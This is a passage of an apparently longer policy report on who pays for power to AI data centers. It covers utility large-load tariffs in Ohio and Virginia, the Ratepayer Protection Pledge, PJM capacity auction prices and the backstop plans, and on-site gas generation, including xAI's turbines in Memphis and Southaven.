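A data center can also leave before it has paid for what the utility built. As Latitude Media points out, its operator can shift computing to another site and stop buying power. Other customers often end up paying the costs left behind, known as stranded costs. Utilities used to serve data centers under the same tariffs as steel mills, which can't easily move. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) concludes that large-load tariffs are the strongest tool now available against stranded costs.

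### The parts of a tariff

Each tariff covers only customers that reach a size threshold. The tariffs of AEP Ohio and Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, both start at 25 megawatts, the same limit that several Ohio cities chose for their bans. AEP Ohio counts all the buildings at one location together, so a developer can't avoid the tariff by splitting a campus into small pieces.

The minimum demand charge is the most important term in these tariffs. Utilities charge large customers for the total energy they use and for their demand, the highest rate at which they draw power. Under a minimum, the customer pays for a set share of the demand in its contract even if it draws less. The minimum applies for the length of the contract and is usually lower for the first few years, while the operator fills the site with computers.

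An exit fee stops a customer from avoiding its remaining charges by closing. Collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, gives the utility something to collect if the customer goes bankrupt.

Separate rules cover the period before the data center opens. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets fees of $10,000 to $100,000 for studying a request. A customer that cancels, or delays by more than a year, must repay everything the utility spent on building for it. That obligation ends when the project is complete, and the utility then relies on its ordinary charges to recover the money.

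Some tariffs also put very large customers in a separate rate class. This lets a commission see what these customers cost to serve and how much they pay, though it doesn't lower anyone's bill.

### A bill for 500 megawatts

A data center that contracts for 500 megawatts with an 85% minimum pays demand charges on at least 425,000 kilowatts. At an assumed $10 per kilowatt per month, it owes at least $4.25 million a month, or $51 million a year, before it pays for any energy.

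Suppose the utility built equipment that costs it $5 million a month, and would recover exactly that amount if the customer used its full contracted capacity. The table shows what happens if the customer uses only half.

| Minimum in the tariff | Demand the customer pays for | Monthly demand charge | Cost left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 MW | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 65% | 325 MW | $3.25 million | $1.75 million |
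| 85% | 425 MW | $4.25 million | $0.75 million |
| 100% | 500 MW | $5 million | None |

AEP Ohio's previous tariff had a 65% minimum, according to the law firm Vorys. Raising it to 85% cuts the leftover cost in this example by more than half, to $9 million a year, which other customers or the utility's shareholders still have to cover.

AEP Ohio's terms for leaving early are strict. A contract can last 12 years, with a four-year ramp followed by eight full years, and the customer can't pay to leave until the end of the ninth year. The fee is then 36 months of minimum charges, or $153 million, which is as much as the customer would have paid in minimum charges by staying for the remaining three years.

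A bankrupt customer may not pay at all, so AEP Ohio requires collateral equal to half of the minimum charges over the full term. With the slowest ramp it allows, that comes to about $277 million in this example. A company with a strong credit rating and more than ten times the collateral in cash doesn't have to post anything. The largest technology companies can probably meet this test, while a smaller developer would have to raise the money or find a sponsor to co-sign.

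The assumed $10 is low for Virginia. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (2026), by Feng, Liu and colleagues at the consultancy E3 and funded by E3 itself, puts the average demand charge under Dominion's new tariff at $244 per kilowatt per year, or about $20 a month, compared with about $12 a month under the old one.

### AEP Ohio and Dominion compared

Dominion's tariff is called GS-5. Virginia's utility commission set its terms in the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025).

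| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion GS-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | January 2027 |
| Customers covered | New data centers of 25 MW or more | Any customer of 25 MW or more whose average demand is at least 75% of its peak |
| Contract length | Up to 4 years of ramp, plus 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of ramp |
| Minimum demand | 85% for large sites, less for sites below about 117 MW | 85% for power lines, 60% for generation |
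| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, waived for the strongest companies | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for good credit |
| Leaving early | 36 months of minimum charges, only after five full years | All remaining minimum charges |
| Reducing the contract | Up to 25%, if another customer takes it over | 20% free, and another 30% if another customer takes it over |

AEP Ohio's customers can buy power from competing suppliers, so its minimum mainly protects the money spent on lines. Dominion also builds power plants, and its 60% minimum leaves more of that spending unprotected. A customer can weaken the protection further by giving three years' notice and cutting its contract by a fifth. After that cut, a 500-megawatt customer's minimum for lines would be 340 megawatts, only 68% of what Dominion had built for.

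Both tariffs treat existing data centers more leniently than new ones. AEP Ohio exempts those it already serves or has under contract, although regulators could change that. Dominion's rules on contract length and collateral apply only to customers who sign in 2027 or later. The commission announced those rules in November 2025, which left developers thirteen months to sign on the old terms.

Lawmakers have considered much tougher terms. A 2025 Maryland bill would have required contracts of at least 20 years after the ramp, a 90% minimum and an exit fee equal to ten years of minimum charges. It died in committee.

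### How many tariffs there are

The Smart Electric Power Alliance (SEPA), an industry nonprofit, counted 104 large-load tariffs and service rules, including proposals, in 37 states at the end of June 2026 (SEPA's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*). The same database had 77 entries three months earlier, of which commissions had approved 51 and were still considering 26, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. Regulators approved 29 tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, Utility Dive reported.

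Latitude Media gets a much lower figure, 25 utilities in 19 states, because it counts only tariffs written specifically for data centers. It says the utilities "filed" these tariffs, whereas Bertolacini and colleagues cite the same count as approvals. The average minimum in these tariffs is 79%.

The minimum load at which these tariffs apply is rising along with the number of tariffs. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that half of the entries in SEPA's database start between 50 and 150 megawatts, and that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a sharp increase in the average threshold since early 2025. A higher threshold fits the size of new AI campuses, but it lets a 40-megawatt data center stay on the ordinary industrial tariff. The number of tariffs is therefore a poor measure of how much data center demand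 they cover.

### Whether data centers pay their own way

Bertolacini and colleagues, who also work at E3, modeled a 100-megawatt data center under GS-5. They assumed Dominion had no spare capacity and had to build or buy everything the site needed. In the model, the data center paid $836 million over the life of the equipment and cost $799 million to serve, for a net benefit of $37 million. With cheaper sources of power the benefit rose to $166 million, and with more expensive sources it became a $92 million loss.

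CloudHQ, a data center company that took part in the Dominion rate case, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. That is a reason to check the assumptions, but the published range includes both positive and negative results, depending on the price of new power. The study also leaves out how data centers affect wholesale prices, including the regional capacity prices that utilities pass on to their customers. GS-5 doesn't control those prices, and its minimum charge for generation excludes Dominion's capacity purchases.

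The benefit to any one household is also tiny, so it would be unlikely to win over an angry ratepayer. Bertolacini and colleagues put it at $0.000027 per kilowatt-hour, or about 3 cents a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

The study makes a better case for GS-5 as insurance against a data center never using any power. The net cost to the system would then be $57 million, compared with $415 million under the old tariff. For the same household, $57 million works out to about 4 cents a month, assuming only one data center fails. If demand for AI collapsed and 10 gigawatts of data centers failed together, the same arithmetic would give about $4 a month, and Dominion would have much more trouble finding other customers for the equipment.

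Virginia's commission had less encouraging figures from 2024, before the new tariff, on the rate of return, which is roughly the profit a class of customers provides on the equipment assigned to it. The customers who will move into GS-5 provided 6.28%, the lowest of any class except outdoor lighting. On high-voltage transmission lines they provided 3.01%, compared with 22.41% from the other large customers in their old class. They covered their running costs, but other classes, including households, contributed more toward Dominion's profit. GS-5's higher charges may narrow the gap.

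A minimum charge can't fix this problem by itself, because if the rate is too low, a minimum of 85% is too low as well. The commission has to decide what share of the total cost each class should pay. It told Dominion to present new ways of dividing power plant costs in its next rate review, in 2027, and transmission costs in an annual filing. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, wanted data centers to pay for the lines that directly serve their campuses and complained that the order hadn't addressed this. Louisa Eberle of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit, told Utility Dive that many states with new tariffs haven't yet addressed how to divide costs, so other customers' rates could still rise.

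In October 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved transmission rules for large customers of Duke Energy Carolinas. Commissioner David Rosner called the rules "meaningful, if imperfect" and said consumer protections were inadequate across the country (Howland 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

The fight over AEP Ohio's tariff shows who expected to gain from the tariff. Ohio's utility commission (PUCO) adopted a settlement signed by AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's official consumer advocate, Walmart and a group that represents low-income customers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others signed a rival settlement (PUCO 2025). The consumer advocate says the rival settlement would have shifted more costs to households (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, *Data Centers in Ohio*, 2026).

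But the state's manufacturers also backed the rival settlement. Their expert witness testified that AEP Ohio's tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). Guaranteed payments could do this by making it safer for a utility to build too much. The manufacturers want to keep their own bills down, but so does the consumer advocate's side, and the commission had heard both arguments when it chose.

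### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Anthropic was not among them. The seven companies agreed to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades the sites require. They would pay for both "whether they use the electricity or not". They also promised to hire locally and to help the grid in emergencies, for example by lending their backup generators.

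The pledge sets no penalty for breaking it and appoints no one to check compliance. It commits companies to "voluntarily negotiate" rates with utilities and states, which leaves rate-setting to the same commissions as before. Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026) noted that it contained no specific new policies to help companies finance or build energy projects. President Trump's accompanying proclamation, on govinfo, goes further, saying the companies "guarantee" that data centers won't increase household electricity costs. A court would struggle to enforce that guarantee because nobody can observe what a family's bill would have been without data centers.

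Officials presented the pledge as an answer to the opposition. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, called it a better approach to affordability than Bernie Sanders's ban on new data centers, and Senator Jon Husted of Ohio said it "solves the problem the people were worried about" (White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026)). In July the administration extended the pledge to utilities, developers and state politicians, and said it would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses (EPA 2026). About 200 more utilities and developers were joining (w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers*).

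Read literally, the companies' pledge to pay for electricity whether or not they use it means a 100% minimum, which is stricter than either AEP Ohio's tariff or GS-5. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed the Ohio settlement, which set an 85% minimum. If a state commission now proposed 100%, it could cite their own pledge in support.

### What ratepayers and their advocates did next

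Ohio's tariff had been in force for more than fifteen months when the state's voters backed restrictions in all 21 local measures on data centers in November 2026. AEP Ohio serves only part of the state, and many of those voters were worried about noise or land as well as bills, so the votes don't prove that the tariff had no calming effect. A better test would compare opinion in AEP Ohio's territory with opinion just across the boundary, before and after the tariff began in July 2025. Still, the votes show that protection on bills didn't end the opposition. Critics in Ohio were also unconvinced by the company's claims of success, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

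The pledge has a similar record. Two months after the companies signed it, more than half of the people in Verasight's poll were still concerned about higher energy or water prices. Many of them may never have heard of the pledge, and others may not have believed it.

Virginia advocates reacted differently to GS-5. The Southern Environmental Law Center welcomed the tariff's "much stronger financial requirements" (*Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025)). Clean Virginia, which campaigns against Dominion's political influence, accused the commission of putting off the question of data center costs (*State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025)). The Piedmont Environmental Council moved on to transmission lines. All three had reason to keep campaigning, because the tariff covered customers who leave early but did not yet settle how to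 divide ordinary costs.

The order that created GS-5 also gave households a simpler reason to be unhappy, because it raised a typical household's monthly bill by $11.24 in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. Members of the public had already told the commission they thought Dominion wanted the increase mainly to subsidize data centers. The commission also cited inflation in materials and labor. North Carolina's regulators likewise approved new data center rates in the same plan that raised rates for other customers (Turner, 2026, *NC regulators approve new rates for data centers in rate hike plan*). Even a tariff that works perfectly can leave people with higher bills, because its benefit is to prevent a larger increase.

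The tariff did end one moratorium on data centers in Ohio. AEP Ohio had stopped accepting new ones in the center of the state because it couldn't tell which requests were serious or build enough lines for all of them. When the commission approved the tariff, it ordered the utility to lift the moratorium. Utility Dive reported that AEP Ohio's forecast of demand from large customers fell from 30 gigawatts to 13 once developers had to commit money. Most of the lost demand probably came from speculative projects, so losing it did the AI industry little harm and shortened the queue for companies that could pay. Even the remaining 13 gigawatts, which the state's manufacturers still consider inflated, would be about half of what Epoch AI projected for AI sites nationwide by late 2027.

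## Capacity auction prices in the PJM power market

A large-load tariff can recover what a utility spends on plants and lines for a data center, but it can't control what households pay for capacity, the commitment that a power plant will be available when demand peaks. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, buys capacity at auction and passes the cost on to electricity users. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day (one megawatt of capacity for one day) for the year starting in June 2024 to $325 for the year starting in June 2028.

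### From a forecast to a price

PJM holds the auction because selling electricity doesn't always earn enough to keep power plants open or to justify building new ones. It normally buys capacity three years before the delivery year, which runs from June through May. It held the latest auction, in July 2026, about 23 months ahead.

The process starts with a forecast of peak demand. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study for New Jersey's utility board, describes how PJM makes the forecast. PJM estimates ordinary demand from weather, economic growth and the appliances people own, then adds the large new customers that utilities report. Most data center demand enters the forecast through these reports. PJM now counts a large addition as firm only if the customer has committed money and made a further commitment, such as a construction or supply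 contract.

PJM then works out how much capacity it needs to keep expected shortages to one day in ten years, using a model that simulates 40,300 years of weather, demand and plant failures. For 2028/29, it needed 20% more than forecast peak demand. The same model determines how much capacity each plant may sell, since some will be broken or short of fuel on the worst days. An eight-hour battery, for example, could sell 70% of its rated output for 2027/28.

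Nearly all existing plants must make an offer. PJM compares the offers with a demand curve it draws itself. The curve gives the maximum price when PJM has bought 99% or less of its requirement, half that price at 101.5%, and zero at 106%. The auction sets one price for each zone, and every plant that PJM selects there receives it, even if its owner asked for much less.

PJM charges each utility or electricity supplier the auction price multiplied by its customers' share of the capacity. That share depends on how much power those customers used in the five hours of highest summer demand, according to *PJM capacity auction opens December 9* (Liu, 2026). The utility or supplier recovers the money through its rates.

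### Why paying in full doesn't protect other customers

Suppose plant owners offer 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $50 per megawatt-day or less, and another 5,000 megawatts at $250. Households and existing businesses need 100,000 megawatts, and new data centers need 5,000.

| | Without the data centers | With the data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-day | $50 | $250 |
| Other customers pay each day | $5 million | $25 million |
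| Data centers pay each day | $0 | $1.25 million |

The data centers pay the full price for everything they use, but other customers still pay $20 million a day more. That money goes to owners of plants that would have run for $50. No utility has an unpaid bill in this example, so a minimum charge or exit fee would have nothing to recover.

I chose these numbers to make the jump large, but any new demand raises the price when spare capacity is scarce. A data center would avoid this by bringing new capacity equal to its own needs. So far very little new capacity is arriving. Power Magazine reported that the July 2026 auction bought only 525 megawatts from new or upgraded plants, down from 2,668 two auctions earlier.

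### Five years of prices

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and totals below. The household column assumes a household with a 3-kilowatt (0.003-megawatt) share of the capacity. At the first price, that household pays 0.003 × $28.92 × 365, or about $32 a year.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total for all capacity bought | Household's yearly share | Simulated price without the cap |
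|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $32 | No temporary cap |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $296 | No temporary cap |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $360 | $388.57 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $365 | $529.80 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $356 | $554.72 |

The household pays $27 a month more at the last price than at the first, or $324 a year. By comparison, Dominion's new tariff would save a household a few cents a month if one data center never used any power.

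The last three prices are nearly equal because all three reached a temporary cap. PJM and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had agreed on a maximum and a minimum price. *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025), by PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, examined the effects of these limits. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the first two of the three auctions, according to Utility Dive. PJM's own simulation gives $13.3 billion for the third. Without the cap, the household in the table would owe $607 for 2028/29.

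The July auction still left the region 6,831 megawatts short of its capacity requirement, with reserves of 14.7% against a target of 20%. PJM says the shortfall increases risk but won't necessarily cause blackouts. It also warns that a price cap can discourage investment in new plants. In the simulation without a cap, however, the extra $13.3 billion would at first have bought only 77 more megawatts. The simulation used plant owners' actual offers, so it can't show whether higher prices would have led companies to build more plants later.

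### What the household sum leaves out

Many customers don't pay the auction price on all their capacity. A utility that owns power plants, or has long-term contracts with them, sells the plants' capacity in the same auction, and that income offsets what it pays. PJM therefore cautions that $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers.

The sum is more realistic in a state like New Jersey, where suppliers buy almost all their capacity through the auction. Lahvis and colleagues found that the state's contracts for default electricity service have generally not protected customers from capacity prices over the long term. Average bills there rose 17% to 20% in 2025.

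Households won't start paying the July 2026 price until June 2028, and retail contracts may spread the change over a longer period. Households also pay for much more than capacity, which made up about 16% of the $67 billion cost of wholesale power in PJM in 2025. Utility Dive's figures imply that capacity caused about a third of that year's increase in wholesale costs. Most of the rest came from the price of energy.

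### The market monitor's estimate

Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers the difference between what suppliers earn in the actual auction and what they would earn in a run that leaves data center load out of the forecast. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) uses the same measure. Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm, told Utility Dive that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions. The split between the first two auctions below is calculated from the firm's percentages and totals.

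| Delivery year | Suppliers' revenue | Attributed to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| Total | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The cap limits the price in the run that includes data centers, which also limits the difference between the two runs. The falling share therefore doesn't show that data centers had less effect on supply and demand.

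The $29.4 billion includes what data centers pay for their own capacity, so households don't pay all of it. For the same reason, the part of the household's $356 for 2028/29 that is due to data centers must be less than 38%, or about $135. The estimate also covers existing data centers, many of which have nothing to do with frontier AI. The monitor acknowledged, in a report summarized by the American Public Power Association, that requiring new data centers to bring their own power would leave the effect of existing ones in place.

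Removing data centers from the forecast while keeping every plant's offer the same probably also overstates data centers' long-run effect on prices. If prices had stayed low, owners might have closed some older plants, and the remaining capacity would have become more expensive.

The monitor's figures also suggest that data centers were not the only cause of the increase. Without data centers, suppliers would have earned about $5.4 billion for 2025/26, more than double the $2.2 billion of the year before.

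### Why the companies can't keep the pledge on their own

Bowring thinks technology companies can't keep their March 2026 pledge under PJM's current rules, because their demand raises the price for everyone else in the same auction. He said PJM has to "run a separate auction" for the companies to keep the pledge.

Under Bowring's proposal, data centers would contract for their own generation where they could. PJM would buy capacity for the others in separate auctions, under 15-year contracts. Bowring argues that this would also suit the companies, since they would get reliable power. Households would no longer pay for capacity that PJM bought for data centers that are never built.

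PJM buys capacity long before it knows which data centers will open, and local opponents may stop some of them in the meantime. If a town defeats a data center after PJM has counted its demand, the town can't get back what customers across the region paid for capacity to serve it. The credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS has warned that opposition makes future construction harder to predict, Utility Dive reported.

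### The case against PJM's model

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say their team spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They had already argued that bills had risen by about 20% mainly because of the auction's design and the way PJM models supply and demand. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of data centers and their power supply, so some of its clients would welcome that conclusion.

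But the market monitor has also criticized the model. PJM counts power plant failures from a 2014 cold spell and a 2022 winter storm when it estimates how much capacity will be available. The monitor has argued that PJM now prepares differently for such weather, so those failures may not predict future ones. PJM replied that there isn't enough evidence that the problem is solved. The consultancy E3, which PJM hired to review the model, suggested improvements but called it generally "fit-for-purpose".

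The timing of the price jump gives the critics some support. PJM first used its new method of rating plants in the auction for 2025/26, which also brought in Dominion's customers. PJM bought 8% less capacity in total, partly because the new method gave many plants less credit. The monitor blamed flaws in the market's design. PJM (2024) answered that adopting the monitor's earlier recommendations would have raised the price to the maximum everywhere.

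Both accounts can be largely right because the demand curve is so steep. PJM's requirement for 2028/29 was 156,013 megawatts. The price falls from the curve's maximum at 99% of that requirement to half the maximum at 101.5%, a difference of only 3,900 megawatts. New data centers can use that much power, and a change in how the model rates existing plants can shift the counted supply by as much. If the price would have been lower without either one, adding the two estimates together or blaming only one cause makes little sense.

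PJM blamed an earlier shortfall on data centers and "global supply chain friction". Lahvis and colleagues also cite slow permitting and investors' uncertainty about future demand and auction rules. Fixing the model wouldn't require money from AI companies, but plant owners would earn less and would probably resist.

### The backstop and the rejected plan

In 2026, PJM tried to separate the cost of serving new data centers from other customers' costs. In August it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve a one-time "backstop" purchase to fill the shortfall of about 6,800 megawatts. Winning suppliers would get contracts of up to 15 years at an average price of at most $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the simulated price without a cap.

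At that maximum, the whole purchase would cost about $1.4 billion a year, far less than the $13.3 billion a year that removing the cap would cost, because only the plants in the backstop would get the higher price. PJM said the plan depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts (Howland 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Maryland's consumer advocate warned that customers could face up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*).

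FERC approved only part of the plan on September 29 because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. FERC suspended the purchase for five months, one day before PJM had planned to start taking offers (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

In October FERC rejected most of PJM's separate plan for large new customers, which would have let PJM cut power to those without matching new generation. The plan would have shifted more of the risk of a shortage to data centers, whatever happened to the price. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

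PJM filed a revised backstop on October 29. It would divide the cost among zones according to the expected growth in large customers' demand between summer 2026 and 2028/29. A zone with no such growth would pay little or nothing. PJM would still bill utilities and suppliers (PJM, 2026), so households in a zone with many new data centers would depend on their state to make the data centers pay. If FERC approves, PJM will take offers in March 2027 and publish results in May.

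The purchase may be very small. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts, because utilities had lowered their forecasts of large customers' demand (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum price, 630 megawatts would cost about $128 million a year. PJM hasn't yet recalculated its target, but a large cut is plausible, because AEP Ohio's forecast also fell sharply once developers had to commit money.

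If the lower forecasts are right, PJM's July auction assumed too much demand. But using them probably wouldn't have lowered the price, because PJM would still have fallen slightly short of its requirement, by 630 megawatts, and at that level the demand curve gives a price well above the $325 cap.

### Who would pay

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
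| Ordinary auction | All customers, at one price per zone | In force |
| Price cap | Plant owners earn less, and all customers accept more risk of shortages | Extended to the 2029/30 auction |
| Original backstop | Utilities and suppliers, with states expected to protect households | Partly approved, suspended |
| Plan for large new customers | Data centers without matching generation could lose power first | Mostly rejected |
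| Revised backstop | Utilities and suppliers in zones where large customers' demand is growing | Awaiting FERC's decision |
| Monitor's separate auction | Data centers, under 15-year contracts | Proposed |

No single regulator has full authority to move the cost onto data centers, because FERC regulates the wholesale auction and states decide which retail customers pay. States also can't replace the auction price with their own. New Jersey and Maryland tried to guarantee new power plants a fixed price for capacity, but federal courts struck down both programs for interfering with FERC's authority over wholesale prices.

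PJM planned to leave new data center demand out of its next auction but dropped the plan after FERC's October decision. The auction is due to run from December 9 to 15 and covers the year starting June 2029, with a price cap of $337.83. The market monitor estimates that using the current forecast will add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs tied to data centers. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates urged PJM to wait until it had removed data centers from the forecast.

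PJM's board refused on November 25, saying a late change would disrupt the market. Two days later the consumer advocates of Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to order a delay. FERC had not ruled by December 4, and its deadline for responses falls two days after the bidding ends, Liu reports.

The five advocates want PJM to buy capacity for data centers separately. They aren't asking anyone to stop building them. Money could therefore address their grievance, and the companies have already publicly promised to cover such costs. But the companies can't settle it by paying a town or signing a tariff with a utility. Unless regulators reopen completed auctions, which they rarely do, customers will keep paying the current prices until at least May 2029.

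## Data centers that supply their own power

Self-supply is one of the options in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. A data center that generates its own electricity doesn't need PJM to buy capacity for it or a utility to build for it, which might take ratepayers out of the dispute. But most developers who plan to generate on site would burn gas, so neighbors could object to a power plant as well as a data center.

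### Three ways to do it

Some data centers plan to run entirely off the grid. Others build a plant on site and also connect to the grid, either for backup or because they need the plant only until the utility can serve them. Both use behind-the-meter power, which is electricity they generate on site without going through the public grid. A developer can also take all its electricity from the grid and pay for a new plant, solar farm or battery somewhere else.

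| Arrangement | What other customers escape | What they may still pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Off-grid | New lines, capacity, and equipment left behind if the data center closes | Dearer gas and dearer turbines |
| On-site plant with grid backup | Most of the energy and some of the capacity | Lines and power plants that stand ready for breakdowns, plus dearer gas and turbines |
| New generation elsewhere | Some or all of the cost of the new plants | Transmission, power when the new source isn't running, and plants that outlast the contract |

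Grid backup can be expensive even if the data center rarely uses it. Suppose a 500-megawatt site needs the grid for 100 hours a year. The utility has to build lines for all 500 megawatts but sells only 50,000 megawatt-hours over them, about 1% of what the site consumes. If the utility recovers the cost mainly by charging for energy, other customers pay for nearly all of those lines. A minimum demand charge would prevent this.

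An off-grid plant still affects bills through the price of gas. Ten gigawatts of simple gas turbines running around the clock would burn about 2% of the gas the United States produces. Utilities also compete with data centers for turbines and pass the higher prices on to ratepayers. These effects are probably small so far, but a utility commission cannot charge an off-grid data center for them.

Paying for generation elsewhere is the least reliable way to protect ratepayers. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is building about $20 billion of power infrastructure for Meta's data center near Monroe, and had assured customers that Meta would cover it. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reports that an Entergy executive acknowledged at an October 2026 hearing that customers could owe money if Meta left early, and even if it stayed for its full 20-year agreement,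 because some plants would still not be paid off. Entergy still expects the project to save other customers $4 billion over two decades but doesn't guarantee it.

Large technology companies signed contracts for more than 40 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *2026 US Data Centers and Energy* (2026). A solar farm can generate as much electricity in a year as a data center uses and still supply nothing on a winter night, when the data center needs power from other plants.

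### Announced and operating capacity

The most quoted figure for behind-the-meter data centers in the US is 56 gigawatts, or about 30% of all planned data center capacity. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, published it in February 2026 in *Bypassing the Grid*. The figure is the combined capacity of 46 data centers that planned to build their own power. Developers had announced about 50 of those gigawatts in 2025. The American Public Power Association and E&E News' *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* both reported the figure in some form, and both got it from Cleanview.

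The number therefore measures developers' plans. Cleanview's chief executive, Michael Thomas, wrote that his team initially doubted many of the projects, because developers often pursue several sites but intend to build only one. In a later edition, Thomas raised the count to 59 data centers and about 90 gigawatts.

*Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running in March 2026, compared with about 114 gigawatts planned, according to the research firm BloombergNEF. Around 7.5 gigawatts were under construction. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants, put American plans for on-site gas at 189 gigawatts by the middle of the year, roughly double the figure six months earlier. Jenny Martos, who wrote the Global Energy Monitor analysis, told Axios that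 it had become nearly impossible to tell fanciful proposals from real ones.

| Count | Scope | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas operating worldwide | 2 |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas under construction | 7.5 |
| Cleanview, February 2026 | US data centers planning their own power | 56 |
| Cleanview, later edition | The same | About 90 |
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | On-site gas planned worldwide | About 114 |
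| Global Energy Monitor, mid-2026 | On-site gas planned in the US | 189 |

Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* estimates that behind-the-meter capacity will reach 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant meets its schedule, but could be as low as 5 gigawatts if delays are common. Epoch AI projected that AI sites would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by around that time, so the grid will probably still supply most of them, and most of the arguments about electricity bills will continue.

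### Speed, cost and the limits on both

Developers build their own plants mainly to save time. A grid connection can take up to seven years in some regions, and Cleanview estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. Suppose on-site power costs $100 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, which would more than double a typical industrial customer's price. A megawatt used all year would then cost an extra $876,000, less than a tenth of the revenue. That revenue must also cover the chips, which are expensive, but a developer that opens even one year earlier can afford very inefficient power.

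Turbines are scarce, and E&E News describes developers using truck-mounted generators and turbines designed for aircraft or cruise ships. These can arrive quickly, but small, simple turbines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than a large modern plant that reuses its exhaust heat.

The site also needs a large gas pipeline nearby with spare capacity, because a 1-gigawatt plant of simple-cycle turbines burns nearly 250 million cubic feet of gas a day. A new pipeline has to cross other people's land, and Coastal GasLink showed how much opponents can add to a pipeline's cost.

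Air permits may be the hardest limit to get around. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a plant like the one in Southaven needs a permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. The applicant has to install the best available pollution controls and show that the plant won't push air pollution past federal limits, and the public can comment. In New Jersey, Microsoft's partner Nebius has struggled to get a permit for a 400-megawatt on-site plant. Seven of the nine blocks of computing in the companies' $17.4 billion deal depend on that plant starting up in 2026.

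### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, trains its chatbot Grok in Memphis, Tennessee. More than 30 temporary gas turbines helped power its first data center there, Colossus 1. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood nearby, fought the pollution. In July 2025 the county health department permitted 15 permanent turbines.

The civil rights organization NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed together. That December, the county's air pollution board voted 6 to 1 to end the appeal after a seven-hour hearing that hundreds of people attended, the Tri-State Defender reported. By then xAI was running a larger set of turbines less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its second data center, Colossus 2. The grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 as soon as the company wanted, according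 to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026).

### Turbines and permits in Southaven

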